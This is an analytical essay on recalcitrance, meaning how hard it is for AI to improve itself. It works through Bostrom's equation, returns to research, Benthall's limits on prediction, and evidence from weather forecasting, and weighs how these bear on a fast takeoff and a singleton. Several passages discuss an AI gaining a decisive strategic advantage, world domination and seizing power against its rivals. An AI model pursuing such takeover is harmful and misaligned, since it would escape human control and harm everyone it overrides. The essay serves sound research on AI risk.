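# Does intelligence get harder to improve as it grows? Recalcitrance in prediction, planning and AI research, and the chance of a singleton

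## What recalcitrance is, and why the chance of a singleton depends on it

Recalcitrance is a measure of how hard it is to make an intelligent system more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considers how long a machine of roughly human ability would take to become far more able than any person. The answer depends largely on whether each improvement to the system takes more or less effort than the one before.

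In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than humans can. That machine could then design a still better one, and so on, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. But the second machine also has a harder design to improve on, because the first has presumably made the improvements that were easiest to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which grows faster, the designer's skill or the difficulty of the job. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find.

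### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the two quantities into a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and may come from engineers, other machines or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed for a given gain in intelligence. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, points out in her summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, that the equation is true by definition. So nothing follows from it without assumptions about how optimization power and recalcitrance change as the system improves.

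Bostrom expects the effort put into improving machine intelligence to grow in two stages. First, as machines approach human level, they will attract interest and money, and more people will work on them. Later, the system will reach what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which it does most of the work of improving itself. From then on, effort will rise with the system's ability.

Grace doubts that the crossover is easy to reach, and she gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's staff also search the web, perhaps for a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5% of their working time. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last. This feedback loop is too small to notice. For the loop to matter, a project's product has to supply most of the project's own inputs, and very few products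 do.

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one.

### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

The length of the takeoff matters because it affects competition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world government, a dominant AI or an effectively enforced treaty would all qualify.

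To produce a singleton, an AI project would first need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". A lead in time matters more when progress is fast. A project that starts three months ahead of its rival has a slightly better product throughout a thirty-year takeoff, but in a takeoff that lasts a week, it finishes before the rival begins. Low recalcitrance raises the chance of a singleton by making a short takeoff more likely. A fast takeoff is neither necessary nor sufficient, however, since states could form a singleton by agreement with no takeoff at all, and two projects could go through a fast takeoff side by side.

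### Why Bostrom expects machines to be easy to improve

Bostrom gives three main reasons for thinking that recalcitrance may be low for AI.

One is hardware. If a human-level system runs on modest equipment, its owners can multiply its capacity many times by buying more. Another is content. Humanity has already written down most of what it knows, and a machine that reads fast could absorb it quickly. The last is algorithms. Researchers might have everything in place except one key insight, and the system's capability would jump when someone finds it.

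Grace finds all three weak. On hardware and content, she asks why a project that could gain from more chips or more text would leave them unused until its machine reached human level. A system that learned to read by reading most of the internet cannot then gain much by reading it again. The later history of language models supports her point about content, since developers trained them on a large part of the public web long before anyone claimed human-level ability for them. One participant in the discussion replied that a machine might be unable to use such resources at all below some threshold, but conceded that one would then have to explain the threshold.

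Grace thinks that two of the chapter's three arguments about algorithms show how people could misjudge recalcitrance, not that it is low. In the first, a system has two ways of solving a problem and uses whichever works better. Observers watch the leading method improve slowly and conclude that the system is hard to improve, until the other method overtakes it. In the second, observers fail to notice progress among systems that all look stupid to them. Both are good reasons to expect surprise, but neither is evidence that the next unit of intelligence will be easy to add. The third argument is that progress may be waiting on one missing insight. Grace accepts that this is conceivable, but she thinks it rarely happens on a large scale, and the same argument would apply to any research project.

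By Grace's account, Bostrom's chapter describes recalcitrance rising in several places. Better public health and diet bring steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement first gets easier and then harder. The internet's contribution will slow as people exhaust the easy gains. Even emulations, which are software copies of human brains, eventually meet diminishing returns. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) therefore goes too far in saying that Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance might rise. It answers him with a model in which recalcitrance does rise.

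Still, Benthall is right about the case that matters most. Grace's step-by-step reconstruction of the argument for a quick takeoff needs the premise that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. She cites pages of the chapter for the premises about rising effort, but none for this one.

### What the equation implies

Suppose the system has passed the crossover and effort grows in step with intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort. Write *I* for intelligence, *R* for recalcitrance and *c* for a constant. Then the equation becomes

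dI/dt = cI / R

and everything depends on how *R* changes with *I*.

If *R* is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to itself, like money at compound interest. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly, by the same amount each year, even though the system puts more and more effort into improving itself. If *R* falls as *I* rises, say in proportion to 1/*I*, then dI/dt is proportional to *I*², and the solution reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time blow-up or singularity.

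The table compares these cases and a fourth, in which *R* rises only as the square root of *I*. All four systems start at an intelligence of 1 and initially improve by 10% a year.

| How recalcitrance changes | Kind of growth | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Blow-up in year 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Constant | Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 |
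| Rises as the square root of I | Quadratic | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 |
| Rises in proportion to I | Linear | 10 | 30 | 70 |

An observer would have trouble telling these systems apart in the first two or three years, but by the time the first had grown eightfold, the last would not yet have doubled.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a narrow band between exponential growth and blow-up, where growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. This happens if recalcitrance falls very slowly, as the inverse of the logarithm of intelligence. The band matters little in this simple equation, but it becomes more important once we consider how long each round of improvement takes.

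### Effort per point and effort per cent

"It keeps getting harder" can mean that a fixed *absolute* gain, such as one more point on some scale, takes more and more effort, or that a fixed *percentage* gain does. Confusing the two is probably the easiest way to go wrong about recalcitrance. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the absolute kind, but economists who conclude that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean the percentage kind.

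Absolute and percentage recalcitrance can move in opposite directions. Suppose a technology's level is 100, and raising it by one point, or 1%, takes 10 researcher-years. Later the level is 400 and a point takes 5 researcher-years, but a 1% gain is now four points, so it takes 20. Absolute recalcitrance has halved while percentage recalcitrance has doubled.

If the technology is itself the researcher, a level of 400 provides four times as much research effort as a level of 100. A 1% gain then takes twice as much work but half as much time, so growth accelerates even though each 1% gain takes more work than the last. An increase in the work needed for each 1% gain therefore rules out an intelligence explosion only if that work grows faster than the research effort that the gains create. In the example, a one-point gain would have to take more work at 400 than it did at 100.

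Intelligence also has no agreed scale. Benthall complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities in his equation. The choice of scale matters because a logarithmic scale turns equal percentage gains into equal absolute ones. A quantity that doubles every year rises by one point a year on a scale that counts doublings. Two observers using different scales could therefore report exponential and linear progress for the same machine.

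The Forethought paper notes that if a quantity reaches infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does so at the same date, so the two observers cannot disagree about a blow-up. They can still disagree about anything short of one, so a claim that recalcitrance is rising or falling means little without its unit.

### The return to research

Economists have a version of Bostrom's equation that they can fit to data. It goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let *A* be the level of a technology. For AI they use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation) that a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Let *E* be research effort, and A′ the speed at which *A* rises. Leaving out a constant,

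A′ = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers getting in one another's way. It is at most 1. If it is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by only about 41%. The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

A′/A = E^λ / A^β

With β above zero, a fixed research staff produces slower and slower percentage growth. To keep the growth rate steady, effort has to rise just fast enough for the top of the fraction to keep up with the bottom, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort is λ/β. This ratio is the return to research, *r*. If *r* is 2, each doubling of cumulative effort brings two doublings of the technology, and if *r* is 0.5 it brings half a doubling. (The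 Forethought paper uses the same letter for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, though the threshold comes out in the same place.)

Researchers have estimated *r* for computer chips and for language models, among other technologies. To see what *r* implies for self-improvement, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *E* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls toward zero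 as *A* rises.

The condition agrees with Bostrom's equation. If λ equals 1, so that researchers do not get in one another's way, the effort needed to raise *A* by one unit is proportional to A^(β−1). As *A* grows, this effort stays constant when *r* is 1, falls when *r* is above 1 and rises when *r* is below 1. Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance is therefore the same as the economists' *r* = 1. The effort needed to raise *A* by one percent is proportional to A^β, so it rises in all three cases.

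The derivation depends heavily on the assumption that research needs only researchers. If AI researchers must also run experiments, and the supply of chips for those experiments is fixed, then doubling the number of researchers speeds up research less than λ suggests. In that case, an *r* somewhat above 1, estimated from a period when labs added staff and chips together, would not be enough.

### Solomonoff's example

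Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, developed a model of self-improvement almost thirty years before Bostrom's book. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and he credited this to several thousand scientists and engineers. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the work would go twice as fast and the cost would halve every two years. Adding more artificial scientists would shorten the halving time further.

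Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after a time that depends on spending. If the annual budget would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community has, they reach it in 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that budget, they take 21.51 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead estimated that scientific capacity would grow a hundredfold over about 11 years.

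Ord simplifies the example by leaving out the spending. Computers double in speed in 2 years, and the digital researchers who design them run on those computers. The next doubling therefore takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so after 4 years the speed is infinite.

This version assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. With a return to research of *r*, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The researchers who do that work run twice as fast as they did before. The time for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times the time for the previous one. (Here λ is 1, which is reasonable for the same researchers working faster, as opposed to more researchers working side by side.)

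| Return to research, r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the third doubling, years | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold), years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise in difficulty | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.66 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 2.8 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 2,046 |

If *r* is 5, the work gets 15% harder with every doubling. This makes little difference, because the series still ends, after about 4.7 years instead of 4. If *r* is 2, it ends after 6.8 years. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 2 years. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 2,000 years.

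Raising *r* from 5 to infinity shortens the time required by months, but lowering it from 1 to 0.5 lengthens that time from a working life to the time since the Roman Empire. This sensitivity is a problem because measurements of AI capability are rough. Ord warns that if the estimates fall anywhere near the borderline, it will be extremely hard to tell from them what the system will do next.

### How far the acceleration could run

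Ord also warns about the end of Solomonoff's series. Reaching infinite speed after 4 years requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in that time, so rounds must eventually take less than a day, then less than a second, then less than a microsecond. Ord calls the duration of a round the generation time. If the generation time has any minimum, a blow-up is impossible, however much each round achieves. It very likely has one, since engineers must still manufacture chips and train models.

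For a rival a few months behind, a minimum doubling time would make little practical difference. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before, and the next five take a month each. The thousandfold gain then arrives after 4.3 years instead of 4.0. From then on, growth is exponential, at twelve doublings a year, rather than a true singularity. Ord makes a similar point: if AI only ran the ordinary course of research at ten times its speed, a decade of progress would fit into each year.

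A ceiling on *A* would matter more. The Forethought paper lists several places where one might lie, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the supply of training data. An explosion could stop at any of them, well short of the limits of intelligence. A ceiling would lower *r* long before it stopped growth. The formulas above treat *r* as a constant for convenience, but Cunningham and colleagues state that it need not be one, so acceleration at one time does not guarantee acceleration later. The chance of a singleton therefore depends on how long *r* stays above 1, as well as on whether it is above 1 today. Three doublings of capability before *r* drops below 1 would give a project a good product, while thirty would improve its capability about a billionfold and pose a much more serious problem for its rivals.

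## An ideal predictor that tries to improve itself

Recalcitrance is hard to measure because intelligence has no agreed scale. Benthall tried to get around this by studying a single task, prediction. A system that improves itself must get better at certain tasks, and prediction is one for which statisticians already know what limits performance.

Benthall's reason comes from Bostrom's own book, which lists "superpowers" that would speed up a takeoff, such as hacking and social manipulation. Hackers have to predict how a network will respond, and manipulators have to predict how a person will. Benthall therefore conjectures that becoming more intelligent in any domain, including self-improvement, partly means getting better at predicting what happens in it. He concludes that if prediction is hard enough to improve, no system can set off an intelligence explosion by itself. Finding that prediction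 is easy to improve would not show that an explosion is possible, because some other necessary task might still be hard to improve.

### Effort and recalcitrance that rise together

Before he turns to prediction, Benthall modifies Bostrom's growth equation so that effort and recalcitrance both rise in a straight line with intelligence:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (pI + q)

Here *a* is the effort the system contributes per unit of its own intelligence, and *b* is the effort of outsiders such as a research team. Recalcitrance starts at *q* and rises by *p* with each unit of intelligence. Benthall suggests that it rises because some discoveries are harder to make than others, and a system will make the easy ones first. Once *I* is large, *b* and *q* hardly matter and the speed of improvement settles at *a*/*p*, so growth is linear.

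Benthall says that the speed approaches *a/p* from below whenever all four numbers are positive, but this is true only if *b/q* is less than *a/p*. If *a* and *p* are both 1, the speed settles at 1. With *b* at 1 and *q* at 10, it starts at 0.1 and rises. With *b* at 10 and *q* at 1, as when a large team works on a system that is still easy to improve, it starts at 10 and falls. The mistake does not affect his conclusion, since growth ends up linear either way.

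His assumption about effort matters more. A more intelligent system might do better research and also earn the money to run more copies of itself. If the quality and number of copies both rise in proportion to *I*, effort rises as *I*². Dividing this by a recalcitrance that rises as *I* gives a speed proportional to *I*, so growth is exponential. If effort instead rises as *I*^1.5, growth is quadratic, which still accelerates but is slower than exponential. Benthall gives no reason to think that effort and recalcitrance rise at the same rate.

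Recalcitrance could also rise linearly and make little difference until very late. Suppose a system starts at human level, defined as 1, and improves by 10% a year at first, and each further unit of intelligence raises recalcitrance by a thousandth of its initial value. The system reaches 100 times human level after 47 years, compared with 46 if recalcitrance had stayed constant. It reaches 1,000 times human level after 79 years instead of 69. The gap becomes large only at 10,000 times human level, which takes 192 years instead of 92.

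When Benthall announced his paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter similarly wrote that his argument needs recalcitrance to rise at least in proportion to intelligence "in the range of interest", and that he had given little support for this. That condition is slightly too strong, since growth stays below exponential even if recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence.

### Bayes' rule and the four factors

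Benthall models the predictor as an agent that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

*H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. The prior, P(H), is the probability the agent gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(D|H), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. The result, the posterior P(H|D), is the probability the agent should give the hypothesis after seeing the data.

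Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and the agent gives the weighted coin a prior of 10%. It then sees five tosses, four of them heads. A weighted coin produces that exact sequence with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082, and a fair coin with probability 0.5⁵ = 0.031. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.0082 and 0.0281. The posterior for the weighted coin is its share of the total, 0.0082 / 0.0363, or 23%, so the agent should assign a probability of 57% to heads on the next toss.

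The table adds more tosses, and a second agent that started with a prior of 50%.

| Tosses | Heads | Posterior for the weighted coin, from a prior of 10% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 23% | 72% |
| 20 | 16 | 84% | 98% |
| 40 | 32 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

After five tosses the two agents disagree sharply, and after forty the prior hardly matters.

Benthall lists four ways in which such an agent could predict better. For each he gives a bound and a level of recalcitrance.

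| Factor | What improves in the coin example | Bound | Recalcitrance, according to Benthall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The agent calculates the 23% more exactly | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | The agent reaches the 23% sooner | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The agent starts closer to the truth | The true prior | Infinite, because the agent cannot alter it |
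| Data | The agent sees more tosses, or more informative ones | None | Unknown |

He argues that the prior is, by definition, whatever the agent did not learn from data, so an agent that changed its prior without evidence would only be guessing. He points out that more data is not always better. If someone records a fair coin's tosses mainly when they land heads, adding records makes the agent's forecast worse. Gathering data also requires contact with the outside world, so he thinks nobody can say how hard that is without a model of that world.

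Benthall concludes that a system cannot get far by rewriting its own code. It would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and if these become harder to obtain as it uses up the nearest supplies, recalcitrance will rise and growth will slow. He expects many systems to compete for these resources, with none of them in control. He also thinks that regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the outcome than the people who design algorithms. His subtitle presents the paper as a refutation of Bostrom, but he concedes in the text that it is not "a decisive argument".

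### How far away the limits are

The most common objection on LessWrong was that Benthall had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which few people dispute. The important question is how hard improvement is just above human level, and we can't infer that from a limit at perfection.

Suppose the effort needed for the next small gain is proportional to 1/(1 − x), where *x* is the system's performance as a fraction of the best possible. The effort is infinite at perfection, as Benthall requires. But the formula gives 1.11 at 10% of the maximum and 1.25 at 20%, so doubling performance from 10% makes improvement only about an eighth harder. At 99% it gives 100. The argument therefore depends on where human-level systems stand on this scale, which Benthall does not estimate.

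Real predictors are probably far from the limit of accuracy. Calculating P(D) means summing over every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses doubles with each yes-or-no question they have to answer. With 40 questions there are about a trillion hypotheses, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs 18 minutes. With 60 questions it needs more than 36 years. Doubling the hardware's speed allows only one more question in the same time. Real predictors therefore have to approximate, and one commenter argued that finding good approximations with little data and memory is the key to reasoning. If reasoning were only repeated use of Bayes' rule, people would differ only in their speed and in what they had seen.

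This undermines Benthall's conclusion that hardware and data matter and code does not. An algorithm that found the few hundred hypotheses worth checking could help more than any hardware a project could buy. Accuracy may offer more room for improvement than any other factor in his table, though there it looks like a matter of rounding errors.

The four factors could also combine into a large gain even if each is bounded. Another commenter counted about 30 places where a system could improve itself and supposed a modest fivefold gain at each, which multiplies to a factor of about 10²¹. This number deserves little weight, because different improvements often remove the same inefficiency, so their gains do not multiply. The combined gain could still be large.

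Another reply, from a Reddit forum on controlling AI, was that everyone already took Benthall's conclusion for granted and assumed that a dangerous system would acquire more hardware and interact with the world. Benthall's result covers a system confined to fixed hardware and data, but a system might need only enough of both to obtain more.

### Whether an agent can change its prior

Benthall's claim that the prior is unalterable is the weakest of the four. It is true by definition for the ideal agent, which has considered every hypothesis from the start, but no physical system has done that. Suppose an agent has only ever considered fair coins. It gives the weighted coin a prior of zero, and since anything multiplied by zero is zero, updating on more tosses will never raise it. But the agent can still notice that something is wrong. A fair coin lands heads 32 or more times in 40 tosses only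 about once in 11,000 attempts, so an agent that sees 32 heads has good reason to change its prior by adding the hypothesis of a weighted coin. If it does, its forecast of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to nearly 80%.

AI developers do something similar when they change a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts. The architecture determines which patterns a model can represent and which it learns easily, and this is much of what a prior does. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, sort self-modification into five kinds: changes to the learning algorithm, to what the system can represent, to its architecture, to the machine it runs on, and to the way it chooses among changes. A change of architecture affects what the system can learn by changing the family of predictors it can express. In Bayesian terms, a predictor outside the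 family has a prior of zero, and a larger family that includes it gives it a prior above zero.

Wang and colleagues also show why enlarging the family can make an agent's learning less reliable. For example, a learner might separate points on a line into two classes with a polynomial curve, and raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. A polynomial of high enough degree can fit any set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit eventually stops being evidence that the learner will classify new points correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples if and only if the capacity of all the families it could reach stays below a fixed bound. A family's capacity is roughly the largest number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. They propose that an agent make a change only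 if it improves results by a set margin on data set aside for the purpose, and if the new family's capacity stays under a cap that depends on how much data the agent has.

These guarantees have to hold for every possible source of data, and a system without them may still learn well in practice. Even so, the theorem suggests a better entry than "infinite" for the prior in Benthall's table. An agent can improve its prior, but its data limit how far it can safely do so, so the recalcitrance of the prior is largely the recalcitrance of data.

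### Data that an agent can choose

The entry marked "unknown" is therefore the important one. An agent can choose which data to gather, whereas Benthall treats the supply of data as set by the environment. To find one item among 1,000 with yes-or-no questions, an agent that asks about one item at a time needs about 500 questions on average, while one that halves the remaining items each time needs 10. More skill can't reduce the number much further, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities. Intelligence lowers the recalcitrance of data at first, but only down to a floor.

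An agent can also learn from existing records, without live interaction, as the researcher Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Chess players spend more time studying published games, guessing each move and then checking it, than playing opponents. An AI could test its predictions about people against recorded conversations in the same way. Sotala thinks that mathematics and software security would also need little contact with the world, though physics would probably need new experiments. His argument is sound, but developers have since trained language models on much of this material, so a future system will have less unused material to learn from.

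Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that a closed system, which learns only from language it generates itself, can keep improving without outside data, limited only by its resources, if its data stay broad and its feedback stays aligned with what an outside observer would count as better. He adds that no method of training language models at the time provided adequate feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, report that training on self-generated data works where a system can check its answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot. They also describe a theoretical result by Zenil that this kind of training cannot improve a language model without limit unless signal keeps arriving from outside or the model gains a new ability to construct symbolic models.

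This evidence supports Benthall on some subjects more than others. A system can use a proof checker to learn what follows from its axioms, which is a gain in accuracy in Benthall's terms, but it learns nothing new about the world. It might therefore improve a lot at mathematics by calculation alone, while on questions about markets or diseases it would soon run out of anything to learn from.

Research on AI lies in between. It needs new data, since nobody can deduce which training method will work best, but the data come from experiments on computers that the project already owns. The recalcitrance of data here comes mostly from the cost of computing, so Benthall's two scarce resources, data and computing, become one. Economists have not settled how much research skill can make up for a shortage of computing. According to Chen and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's estimate, based on data from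 four leading labs, gives opposite answers under two reasonable models.

### Uncertainty that accumulates

Benthall's argument is about limits on the agent, but the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that the world itself limits prediction. His argument, made in a review of Bostrom's book that Sotala quotes at length, is that any model of a complicated system has to simplify it, and the resulting errors accumulate as the forecast reaches further ahead, until at some point "things become too misty to compute any more". More computing power does not help much beyond that point, because reducing the uncertainty takes exponentially more computation. Since decisions depend on predictions, Lawrence concludes that intelligence has a limit too.

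Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every month. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by one month, and making the initial measurements a thousand times as precise extends it by about ten. If we measure a predictor by how many months ahead it can forecast, each further month takes twice the precision of the one before, so recalcitrance rises far more steeply than Benthall's straight line.

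Sotala accepts that such limits exist but argues that we have no reason to think humans are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. If errors doubled every month, predicting 200 days further ahead would have required information about a hundred times as precise. Superforecasters had no such advantage, and they also beat professional analysts who had access to classified data. Most of the difference must have come from how they used what they knew. So neither the limit that Lawrence describes nor a lack of data held the ordinary forecasters back.

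Sotala also argues that the size of the birth canal, the brain's energy use and the speed of nerve signals limit human intelligence, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the returns to intelligence ran out at the same level. He cites a long-running study of gifted young people, in which 3.8% of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1% of ability later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of those in the highest quarter and 19% of a group selected at one in 10,000. The study is evidence that additional intelligence remains useful, but it doesn't measure recalcitrance, which is how hard additional intelligence is to produce.

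Lawrence expected the ceiling to be far above present intelligence, so he and Sotala disagree less than they seem to. Sotala also claims in his preprint that takeovers within days or weeks "remain within the range of plausibility". He bases this on finding no lower bound on the time required, which is a weak reason to expect a fast takeover. The abstract of his revised manuscript no longer mentions days or weeks.

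### From prediction to planning

A planner has to predict what its actions will do. Sotala builds this into his definition of intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will best serve one's goals. Any limit on prediction therefore limits planning. Prediction can also depend on planning, because a predictor that chooses its own experiments has to plan them.

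The limit is looser if the planner can correct its mistakes. A plan of 20 steps, each of which works as predicted 90% of the time, succeeds only about 12% of the time if every step must work at the first attempt. Raising the figure for each step to 95% brings this only to 36%. But if the planner can see that a step has failed and try it again, it will finish all 20 steps in about 22 attempts on average, even at 90%. Sotala likewise argues that no AI could work out a complete plan for world conquest in advance, but that one could still react to events faster and better than its opponents, as a strong player does in a game that nobody can calculate to the end.

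This analogy offers a would-be singleton limited comfort. A chess player who loses a pawn can carry on, but if a project tries to seize power and fails, its rivals or its own government may shut it down. The limits on prediction matter most for steps that a planner cannot repeat. A project with better forecasts than its rivals would have an advantage at every step, but unless it was also much faster, the rivals would have time to respond between steps.

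## Forecasting the weather and world events

Weather services have compared their forecasts with the actual weather every day for decades, so weather is one of the few subjects where we can see how hard it is to improve predictions. To make a forecast, a computer first estimates the present state of the atmosphere from satellite, balloon and ground measurements. It then divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses the laws of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature and moisture in each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast.

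### A hundred times the computing for each extra day

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, report that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead gained about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power grew about tenfold every five years over the same period, so each extra day came with roughly a hundredfold increase in computing.

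Other inputs grew too, and by 2015 weather centres were using about ten million observations a day. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, once worse than those for the Northern, caught up after 1999, when the centres learned to make better use of satellite data. Bauer and colleagues say the contributions of models, methods and data are difficult to separate because each makes the others more useful.

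Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much computing contributed to better weather forecasts. They compared the average error in daily high and low temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US weather agency, with the capacity of its supercomputers, which grew by about 50% a year. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Errors fell almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Ten times as much computing went with an error about a third of a degree lower for every forecast from three to seven days ahead. Computing accounted for 94% of the variation in three-day errors and 73% in seven-day errors.

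These percentages probably overstate what computing did alone. Anything else that improved steadily over those 45 years, such as satellites or the understanding of clouds, would correlate with the errors almost as well. Thompson and colleagues instead base their causal claim on experiments in which NOAA lets a calculation run for longer than a real forecast would allow, to see whether the result improves. These experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but not that it explains 94% of the progress. A third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing is better understood as the rate of progress when data and science were improving too.

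The choice of unit matters here too. The straight line implies that each *absolute* gain of a third of a degree takes ten times as much computing as the last. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve in percentages, on which 1% more computing lowers the three-day error by about 0.04%. The two fit the past data about equally well, but their projections differ. Halving the 2017 error, from 3.0°F to 1.5°F, would take about 35,000 times as much computing on the straight line and about 300 million times as much on the percentage curve. If computing grew by 50% a year, those increases would take about 26 and 48 years.

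On either fit, recalcitrance rises far more steeply than the straight line Benthall assumed. Forecasts improved steadily only because the effort came from outside and grew exponentially, as chips became cheaper and governments bought more of them. A system that relied on its own skill for further effort would have stalled. Forecasting six days ahead instead of five would make it 20% more capable, but the next day would take a hundred times as much effort.

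### Why small errors ruin a forecast

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in the starting state grows at a rate roughly proportional to its size, and therefore exponentially. If a forecast puts a storm slightly too far west, the storm meets slightly different winds, which push it further off course.

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless after 10 days, when the error is 32 times its starting size. Each halving of the starting error adds two days, so enough halvings would allow any lead time, as in the earlier example of errors that double every month.

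Edward Lorenz, the founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Errors in small features such as gusts and individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the large systems. The smaller the starting error, the faster it grows at first, so each halving of the error extends the forecast by less than the one before. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. The last column of the table is for the case where each halving adds half as many days as the one before.

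| Starting error | Days of useful forecast if errors always double in two days | Days if each halving buys half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 12 |
| 1/4 | 14 | 13 |
| 1/32 | 20 | 13.9 |
| About 1/1,000 | 30 | 14.0 |

The extra days in the last column add up to 4, like the doubling times in Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, so no measurement, however precise, can extend the forecast past 14 days. These numbers are illustrative, and real estimates come from simulations.

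*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated it from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are only a little longer. A 2019 study estimated that cutting errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Detailed simulations have put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

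Better measurements can still improve forecasts a great deal before the limit is reached. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 that went badly wrong, with errors that seemed to start over the tropical East Pacific, where few instruments measure the wind. When researchers reran the forecast and kept conditions in that region close to what had happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. Benthall left the recalcitrance of data as unknown, and this case suggests that it depends heavily on which data are missing. Weather centres use only 5 to 10% of the satellite data they receive, because that fraction holds most of the useful information. Wind measurements over the tropics could improve forecasts much more than extra satellite readings of the same kind, which would add little.

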